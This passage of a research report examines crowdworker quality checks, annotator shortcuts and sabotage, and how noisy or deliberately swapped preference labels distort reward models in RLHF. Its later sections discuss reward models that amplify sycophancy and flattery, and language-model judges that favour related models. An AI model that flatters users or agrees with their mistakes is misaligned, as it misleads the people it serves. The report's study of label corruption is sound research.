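McInnis and colleagues posted a task with a programming error, and within minutes 36 workers had emailed them and the team's Turkopticon ratings had plummeted. The researchers took the task down and answered everyone, and their ratings ended the day higher than before. A requester who didn't want to make amends could open a new account with no history, but the rules allowed each worker only one account.

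Besides warnings, workers shared advice about requesters and ways to do tasks. Gray and colleagues interviewed 118 crowdworkers in India and surveyed workers there and in the United States. One interviewee, Fareed, had more rejections when he was new, because he didn't know the requesters or their instructions. A neighbour told him which requesters answered questions and showed him how to do unfamiliar tasks, such as finding street addresses in places he had never been. Other workers taught each other keyboard shortcuts and search techniques, and one married couple swapped tasks so that each did the kinds they were better at.

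Help with instructions can make labels more accurate, but help with answers makes them less independent (see the section on agreement). Either kind of help may also look like fraud to an outsider. A group of friends in Hyderabad used separate internet connections because they worried that the platform would suspend their accounts for sharing one. Operators keep their criteria for suspension vague to make cheating harder, so honest workers have to rely on rumours about what is safe.

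In the survey of 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers mentioned earlier, those in touch with at least one other worker reported an average approval rate of 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the rest (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016, *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*). By these figures, requesters had rejected 1.4% of the connected workers' work, little more than half the 2.6% rate for the others. The connected workers also tended to find the researchers' task sooner. However, they were more experienced on average, and the survey can't show whether contacts helped people avoid rejection or successful workers were more likely to make contacts.

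### Honest workers with less skill

A worker who tries hard but isn't very good at the task may still fail quality checks, even with good advice. Suppose an honest worker gets 75% of two-choice items right. On the ten-question gold check in the opening example, which required eight right answers, this worker would fail 47% of the time. Someone who copied answers from a language model that is right 85% of the time would fail only 18% of the time.

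Yet the honest worker's labels are useful. A majority vote among five such workers is 90% accurate if their mistakes are independent. A requester who removes everyone who fails the gold check would lose nearly half of these workers at the first check. Comparing workers with the majority can also penalise the most skilled.

A statistical model can use imperfect answers instead of discarding them. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for combining doctors' assessments of patients. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses this to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the simplest two-choice case, a worker who is right with probability p gets a weight of

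log(p / (1 − p)).

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10, and a guesser gets zero. Two 75% workers who agree therefore exactly offset one 90% worker who disagrees. The model can also correct consistent mistakes. Someone who rates every response one point too low is always wrong, but the requester can add the point back.

This method works only if each worker has labelled enough items. A guesser can easily match the score of someone who is right 75% of the time over ten items, but rarely over 100. The requester also has to buy several labels for each item. The method handles shared mistakes and unusual opinions little better than a majority vote does.

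Many of the workers in the 2023 survey considered two cruder filters, minimum response times and Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status, biased and largely ineffective. Amazon gave Masters status to selected workers.

### Why almost everyone has a good rating

Approval rates were also a poor guide to quality because most were so high. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016) note in *Boomerang* that workers' rates were often above 97% regardless of the quality of their work. A requester who approves poor work avoids complaints, but this harms the next requester who trusts the rating. Workers also have reason to rate requesters generously, since they are already partway through a task when they realise the requester is bad and gain little from reporting it. When nearly everyone has an excellent rate, a few unfair rejections can drop a good worker's rate below those of many poor workers.

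Boomerang was a rating system in which the ratings people gave affected whom they were likely to work with later. Workers whom a requester rated highly got access to that requester's future tasks earlier than workers with low ratings. Tasks from requesters whom a worker rated highly appeared at the top of that worker's task list.

Gaikwad and colleagues had 35 requesters rate workers on three tasks. Requesters with an ordinary rating system gave the top mark to an average of 15.2 workers out of 21. Those using Boomerang, a system in which their ratings affected who did their next tasks, gave it to only 8.7. Each requester then chose the best of three workers, ten times. The earlier ratings predicted an average of 3.9 of the ten choices under the ordinary system and 4.6 under Boomerang. Random guessing would get 3.3, so the ordinary ratings were little better than guessing, and the Boomerang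 ratings still left out much of what requesters thought. In a similar test with 42 workers rating requesters, Boomerang raised the number of correct predictions from 4.5 to 5.6.

Boomerang also showed workers how often each requester rejected people with ratings like theirs, so a requester who rejected good work would scare off good workers, and one who accepted everything would attract careless ones. In an experiment with 12 requesters, those who knew about this display correctly accepted or rejected 78% of submissions, compared with 66% for the others. Gaikwad and colleagues also found that workers responded to the rejection rates when choosing tasks, which supports what McInnis's commenters said about avoiding risk. The experiments were short and small, and 12 requesters are too few to show how large the effect would be on a busy platform.

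### Suspension in AI training work

Companies that supply AI training data can suspend an annotator's account, which immediately ends all of that person's work there. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The two groups recruited people through social media and worker networks. The union campaigns for better conditions in this work, and people with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

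Of those surveyed, 31% said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those suspended got no pay during the suspension. The text also describes the 31% as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two figures must be wrong. When asked about their employer's standards for staying in good standing, 14% thought they were completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear.

Good annotators can fail even a clear standard. One worker at the contractor GlobalLogic described a 97% accuracy target, with guidance that didn't cover the range of AI responses they had to rate. Even with perfect guidance, an annotator whose true accuracy was exactly 97% would miss the target in about a third of 100-item reviews.

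One former Outlier worker lost access for three months for supposedly breaking the community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply, and the worker regained access only after a manager they knew intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them without good reason. This is plausible, but it is only the worker's side of the story.

Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers often preferred that people raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. An expert can protect their average by writing what a non-expert will approve, even if it is less accurate. Annotators can also avoid the tasks most likely to hurt their record. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time allowed was too short. If careful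 people skip, the hardest items will go to people willing to rush.

Losing access can also mean losing money already earned. Data labellers in Kenya told the news agency AFP that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, suddenly cut them off in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale AI acknowledged reducing its presence in the country.

### Deliberately bad ratings

An annotator who resents the work but keeps doing it can spoil it on purpose. One anonymous contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose responses at random or picked the worst ones. They said they wanted to sabotage the training and had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. This is only one person's account, and the motive they gave was an objection to the work itself, not anger about a rejection. The nearest evidence on unfair treatment is Chen and Horton's wage-cut experiment,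 but any workers who did worse there may have made less effort rather than spoiled the work deliberately.

Satisficing saves effort, so it mostly adds random errors or favours whichever answer is easiest. A resentful annotator may instead push the labels in a chosen direction. Suppose careful annotators prefer response A to B 80% of the time. If a tenth of the annotators choose at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that tenth deliberately choose the response they think is worse, it falls to 74%, which is twice as large a drop. Random choices also can't make B win on average, but deliberate reversals can if more than half of the annotators make them, which could be a small group on a subject that few people rate.

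An annotator who reverses every answer is easy to catch because they do far worse than chance on gold questions. Dawid and Skene's method could even recover useful labels from their answers. An annotator who answers the obvious items honestly and sabotages only the close calls would be much harder to find. A larger bonus gives someone who does just enough to get by a reason to take more care, but a saboteur may be willing to give it up, and a stricter check might only increase their resentment.

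### What happens without removal

Requesters still have good reasons to reject work and remove people. Careless workers finish items faster, so they take more than their share of any batch that is open to everyone. In the opening example, honest work took 60 seconds an item and guessing took 10. If one worker in ten guesses and everyone works the same hours, the guessers complete 40% of the items, leaving less work and pay for careful workers.

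Careless work can also lower the price of labels. Gaikwad and colleagues compare crowdsourcing to what George Akerlof called a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and sellers of good products leave. Suppose a careful label is worth 12 cents to a requester and a careless one 2 cents, and careful workers won't accept less than 8 cents. If half of the labels are careless, the average label is worth 7 cents, so the requester can't afford to pay 8 and the careful workers leave. If the requester removes enough careless workers to make 80% of the labels careful, the average rises to 10 cents, which is enough to keep the careful workers.

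Honest workers therefore benefit from accurate removal, but unfair rejections reduce that benefit. A careful worker who expects to lose the pay for one item in ten would need 8.9 cents an item instead of 8, not counting any harm to their approval rate.

One worker in McInnis and colleagues' study suggested that a survey could stop as soon as someone failed an attention check and let them return the task without a rejection. A worker who made an honest mistake would lose a few minetes but keep their approval rate, and the requester wouldn't have to pay for answers they didn't trust. But stopping immediately also shows dishonest workers which question was the check, and they can tell others.

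## What shortcut labels do to models trained on human feedback

A developer training a reward model usually sees only which response each annotator chose, so careful judgments, guesses and answers copied from a chatbot are all used to train the model. The damage depends on how many labels are shortcuts and, even more, on whether the shortcuts tend to favour the same kind of response.

### Guesses and one-sided errors

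In the Bradley–Terry model from the opening section, the gap between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If a share P of the labels favour the first response, the best-fitting score gap is log(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose a share p of honest judges prefer response A to response B, a share θ of the labels are honest, and the shortcut labels favour A at a rate q. The share of all labels that favour A is then

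θp + (1 − θ)q.

Most pairs get only a few labels, so these shares are best read as averages over many similar pairs, such as pairs where response A is more flattering.

Suppose 40% of honest judges prefer A to B, and 30% of the labels are shortcuts. If the annotators taking shortcuts guess at random, A's share of the labels is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.43, so most labels still favour B. If they copy a chatbot that picks A 90% of the time, A's share is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.55, so most labels favour A.

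Collecting more labels doesn't bring either figure back to 0.40, but with guessers it does make the right order clearer. The chance that most labels favour A, the wrong result, falls from about 8% with 101 labels to almost zero with 1,001. With copiers, the same increase raises that chance from 84% to 99.9%.

Guessing can't reverse which of two responses, A or B, the labels favour on average, because it only moves each response's share of the labels closer to one half. One-sided errors can reverse it. If A is chosen in a share p of honest labels, with p below 0.5, and in a share q of one-sided labels, with q above 0.5, the preference switches from B to A once one-sided labels make up more than (0.5 − p) / (q − p) of the total. With q at 0.90, that threshold is 43% if honest judges favour B by 80 to 20, 20% if they favour it by 60 to 40, and 11% if they favour it by 55 to 45.

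The next stage of training can magnify these differences. The developer adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which training multiplies the odds of the model writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is A's score minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that λ is 0.1 and that the model was equally likely to write either response before training.

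| Labels | Share favouring A | Score gap | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 40% | −0.41 | B is 58 times as likely as A |
| 30% guesses | 43% | −0.28 | B is 17 times as likely as A |
| 30% copied from the chatbot | 55% | +0.20 | A is 7 times as likely as B |

Weakening the penalty can make up for the smaller gap when annotators guess, but when they copy, it makes the model even more likely to write the response that most people like less.

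Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on another possible source of one-sided error. They suggest that annotators under prolonged stress may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort, but they present this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it. They also show how shared conditions reduce the value of a large workforce. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

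### Which way the labels lean

Real models can be nearly as biased as the invented chatbot that favours A 90% of the time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, then asked people and language models to choose between versions. Three commercial models favoured the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If 30% of annotators copied a model that favoured flattery 80% of the time, and the rest chose the flattering version half the time, 59% of the labels would favour flattery. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a preference that people in the study didn't have.

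The human figures come from only 100 pairs for each trait, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are old. Newer ones may have weaker or different biases. A chatbot's choice may also depend on the source of the responses. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favoured models trained on data from related models. The average bias score was 19.3% when the data-generating model was derived from the judge, and 2.8% when the two came from different series in the same family.

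Honest labels can be one-sided too. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

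An annotator may sincerely find an agreeable answer more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. A developer who finds that a reward model favours flattery therefore can't conclude that the annotators were cutting corners.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

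In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately added wrong labels to training data to test how much damage they do. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, picked at random, and trained two reward models on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

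A swapped label does more harm than a guessed one, because a guess matches the original label half the time. So swapping 10% of labels is like having 20% of annotators guess, and swapping 50% is like having everyone guess. The table shows how DeBERTa's accuracy fell, where accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of guesses | Fall in accuracy |
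|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points, to about chance |

The reward margin, which is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, fell much faster. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's halved at 32.6%. That is equivalent to about a third of annotators guessing for DeBERTa and two-thirds for Gemma.

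This is what we would expect from the mixture formula. Random errors shrink the gap between two responses but leave the better one ahead, and accuracy depends only on which one is ahead. With clean labels, the model made confident correct predictions on 39% of test pairs. With half of the labels swapped, it made almost none. Confident mistakes didn't increase, so the model had lost its strong preferences without learning the opposite ones.

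Wu worries that developers who watch only accuracy won't notice the damage. This is a fair point, but a smaller margin doesn't always mean a worse reward model. If every margin shrinks by half, halving the penalty λ gives the same trained model. The changed rankings are a better sign of trouble. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because these changes agreed with the test labels nearly as often as they disagreed. Some of the rankings would probably have changed anyway, since two models trained on the same labels with different random starts don't rank every pair alike.

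Developers can catch corrupted labels if they have clean data to compare them with. Wu trained five models on each version of the data and could detect even the 10% swap with a statistical test. But developers rarely have data they know to be clean. Wu mentions a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

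### Errors on close calls

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels by targeting either the pairs with the largest reward margins, which are the easy ones, or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the easy pairs left most of the reward margin intact, while swapping them on the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated it in both models. DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model when the easy pairs were swapped and 40% when the small-margin pairs were, close to the 44% it reached when half of all labels were swapped at random.

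Close calls matter partly because a reward model learns little from pairs it already gets right. In Bradley–Terry training, each label moves the scores in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label. If the model already scores the chosen response 3 points higher, that factor is 0.05. If it scores the two responses equally, the factor is 0.5, ten times as much. Much of the training signal therefore comes from correct labels on close calls, and losing them substantially weakens training.

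This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on an easy pair pushes with a force of 0.95. Swapped easy pairs should therefore do serious harm as well, and it isn't clear why they did so little. Possibly the correct labels on other fairly easy pairs outweighed them.

The test also exaggerates the errors careless annotators would make. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, but an annotator who guesses on close calls would reverse only about half of them. The targeted swap is more like the labels from a workforce using a shortcut that consistently gives the opposite answer to careful judgment on difficult pairs. That could happen if many annotators ask the same chatbot only when they are unsure.

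### Picking the best of many responses

Reward models are used to improve another model's output, so Wu also tested how corrupted labels affect that use. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses. Reward models trained on corrupted labels picked the response they rated highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the reward model trained on clean labels scored the picks. When a clean model did the picking, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero, no better than picking a response at random.

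Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew. This would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who judges progress by the reward model's scores would see steady improvement in every case.

The scores from the model trained on noise had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. The labels no longer contained any information, so this correlation presumably came from the model's starting state or the training procedure. The clean model also scored longer responses slightly higher.

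The main limitation of these experiments is that Wu introduced the errors instead of observing workers taking shortcuts. Random swaps are a reasonable stand-in for guessing, but less so for copied answers, which are likely to be biased in one direction. Wu tested selection, not a full round of reinforcement learning, and both reward models were small by current standards. The clean model that scored the picks was also trained on HH-RLHF, so a high score means agreement with those labels, not necessarily with people in general.

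HH-RLHF was noisy before Wu changed it. Its annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of pairs. Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure at 39%. If researchers and annotators had made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. The estimates differ so much partly because there may be no right answer when two reasonable people prefer different responses.

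### Reasons written after the choice

Some requesters ask annotators to explain their choices, hoping that someone who guessed won't be able to give a good reason. Another of Wu's experiments suggests that people can convincingly explain a choice they didn't make.

Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For some pairs, a second page then showed the response they had selected and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, this page instead showed the response they had rejected, without telling them. Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the switches went unnoticed or unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 people didn't object to any of their four switches.

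In one case, a participant chose a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

| What the written reason matched | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Participant objected to the switch | 18 |
| The response they had really chosen | 69 |
| The rejected response shown on the page | 42 |
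| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 |

The second row suggests that 91% overstates how many people were fooled. Many participants wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, and some who had never objected to the switch described it in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have thought it was a glitch, or not wanted to trouble a requester who could reject their work. Language models did most of the categorizing, with some manual checking, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

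Such reasons are still a weak check on labels. The reasons given for switched choices were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write. A reviewer who compared each reason with both responses could have flagged the 69 that matched the wrong response. The 42 that matched the switched response would have passed, and so would most of the vague ones, probably, since honest annotators also write things like "Good response."

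An annotator who picks a response at random could still write a plausible explanation by looking at the response afterwards and finding something to praise. Wu didn't test this directly, and the experiment hid the other response, which made a mismatch harder to notice. Still, the experiment gives requesters little reason to treat a plausible explanation as proof that the annotator thought before choosing. A request for specific evidence, such as the sentence that contains a factual error, would be harder to satisfy this way, though a chatbot could supply that too.

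### Careless, undecided or sincerely different

Developers can also look for bad labels by checking whether each annotator rates similar items consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by finding cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items. They counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. About 20% of the comparisons in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. As mentioned earlier, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

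Some of the differences were extreme. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed mainly in wording.

In PluriHarms, annotators above the median for inconsistency rated harm about 13 points lower, on average, than the others. Removing highly inconsistent annotators therefore reduced noise but also moved the average towards the stricter raters. Whether this is an improvement depends on why those annotators were inconsistent.

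These annotators may have been careless. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50. If careful people would give a set of prompts an average of 75, a group that clicks at random half the time would average 62.5, which looks like a more permissive view of harm even though nobody in the group holds that view. If carelessness is the explanation, removing these annotators cleans the data.

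Ghafouri and colleagues think carelessness explains only part of the inconsistency in annotators' answers. They say that people who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently were still inconsistent on other items, and that this inconsistency varied with the content and wording of the prompts. In their view, many annotators had no settled opinion to report. Psychologists have long known that people will answer survey questions even when they have no view, or will form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given very different ratings to identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, and only four to problems such as misreading.

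This evidence doesn't rule out low effort. An annotator who judges the easy items properly and gives up on the hard ones would also pass attention checks, answer clear-cut items consistently and contradict themselves on the rest. The classification relied largely on the content of each exchange, and a random rating of a greeting could come from someone who had no opinion or from someone who wasn't reading. Giving a random half of annotators more time and better pay would help separate the two explanations, because consistency should improve more among careless annotators than among undecided ones.

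People who sincerely hold an unusual but settled view give the same answer each time, so a consistency check should exclude fewer of them than an agreement check would. It can still remove a point of view by accident if the people who hold it find the questions harder, or if a different view makes inconsistency harder to see. For example, someone who rates every prompt at 100 can never differ from their own earlier rating by 15 points. This ceiling might explain some of the link between consistency and strictness.

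Consistency is also easy to fake. According to *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), spammers on subjective tasks are often less random than honest annotators, so filters for unusual behaviour can remove people with minority opinions and keep the spammers. Two consistent annotators may also be answering different questions. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting, both would pass a consistency check.

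The 18.6% figure also needs some caution, because removing annotators at random would reverse some close votes too, especially where few people rated each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people improves a reward model.

Coyne distinguishes between the roles annotators can play, and the role affects whom a developer can reasonably drop. If a developer wants annotators to apply the company's standards, it can drop anyone who applies them unreliably. If annotators are supposed to have a say because they represent the public, dropping undecided people makes the group less representative, even when their individual labels are of little use. Their indecision may accurately reflect what much of the public thinks about a borderline case.

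### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer can give some annotators' labels less weight instead of removing those annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called reliability-guided preference optimization. It first uses Dawid and Skene's method from the previous section to estimate how reliable each annotator is and which response is really better. It drops pairs it judges to be ties.

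The remaining pairs then count for more or less in training, depending on how strongly reliable annotators agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, the agreement score is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

The score is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the vote is evenly split. With five equally reliable annotators, a 4–1 vote scores 0.28 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.03. The method narrows these differences so that close votes still count. With its scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 pair 0.64 and a 3–2 pair 0.51.

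Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets, two language models and three standard training methods, for a total of 12 comparisons with ordinary training. All three methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the new method did better in all 12 comparisons after scores were adjusted for answer length. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, it did better in ten and slightly worse in two.

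Most of the gains were a few points or less. In a typical case, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that had performed poorly on one of the datasets. With SimPO on that dataset, one model's unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, which was still below its 31.6% before any preference training.

The reliability estimates seem to have contributed more than the weights. They also increased the share of pairs treated as ties from about 12% to about 30% in both datasets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding close calls, although removing the pairs on which annotators said they were least confident helped less. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean people would prefer the results.

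The method is designed to correct scattered mistakes, which do the least damage even when uncorrected. It assumes that each pair has one true preference and that annotators make their errors independently. The first assumption means that a steady minority view counts as error. The second fails when people share a shortcut. If three of the five annotators on every pair copy the same chatbot, they always form a majority. The method would then take the chatbot's answers as the truth, rate the copiers as highly reliable and give less weight to the two honest annotators.

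The method also needs several labels for each pair and a record of who gave them. One of the two datasets had no such record, so Huang and colleagues grouped labels by their position in the list of annotations, as if the first label on every pair had come from the same person. They still found improvements, but the reliability scores for that dataset don't describe real annotators.

### Correcting a known lean

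A developer can correct one-sided errors if it has some trusted labels and knows which of the others to suspect. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a developer openly uses a language model to produce most of the labels. Simply adding some human labels to the model's labels does little to correct the model's bias. If 10,000 model labels favour response A 90% of the time and 500 human labels favour it 40% of the time, the combined share is still almost 88%.

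The developer can make better use of the 500 human-labelled pairs by having the model label them too. The model's share on those pairs is 50 points too high, so the developer can subtract 50 points from its share on the rest. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the quantity that training minimises, and also adjust for differences between the two sets of responses. In their tests on summarisation, dialogue and film-review-style sentiment tasks, the corrected models performed nearly as well as models trained entirely on human labels.

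Covert model use makes this much harder, because the developer doesn't know which labels are copied and which are honest. A trusted set can still show that the labels overall favour, say, flattery. But it must be large enough to measure that bias on each kind of prompt, and the people who produce it must work without a chatbot. *CleanRM* (2026), which also tries to learn from mostly noisy labels and a few clean ones, notes that error rates can vary greatly between pairs and calls the problem open.

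### When a model's help improves the labels

So far, the target has been p, because the developer wanted to know what honest people prefer. But when a question has a right answer, the developer wants that answer even if most people get it wrong. Suppose honest annotators pick the response with the correct calculation 70% of the time, and 30% of them start copying a model that is right 95% of the time. By the same formula that showed harm to labels of taste, the share of correct labels rises from 70% to 77.5%.

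The Skywork project, which openly allowed annotators to use chatbots and search engines, is the best evidence for this approach. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI had people verify a relatively small set of labels, then used language models to label similar pairs with the human-verified examples as a guide. They repeated this for eight rounds, concentrating on the kinds of pairs their reward model got wrong. Later they filtered tens of millions of pairs automatically and kept 26 million. Their reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model they tested was almost nine times as large and averaged 73.8.

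Labels that are reliably wrong are as informative as reliably right ones if the developer knows to reverse them. When the researchers reversed the labels on the pairs that the process had rejected and added those pairs to the training set, the average rose to 88.6.

But the language models helped little on their own. In a single-round test, filtering new pairs with them alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding 12 million more pairs without filtering didn't improve on the starting model. The language models were from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better without human help, at least on mathematics, code and factual questions.

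The case for guided model labels is weaker for matters of taste. They can help there too, since Skywork's model scored 77.3 on a benchmark of real users' preferences, compared with 64.2 for the best earlier open model. However, Liu and colleagues cite another team's finding that reward models keep improving with more data on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.
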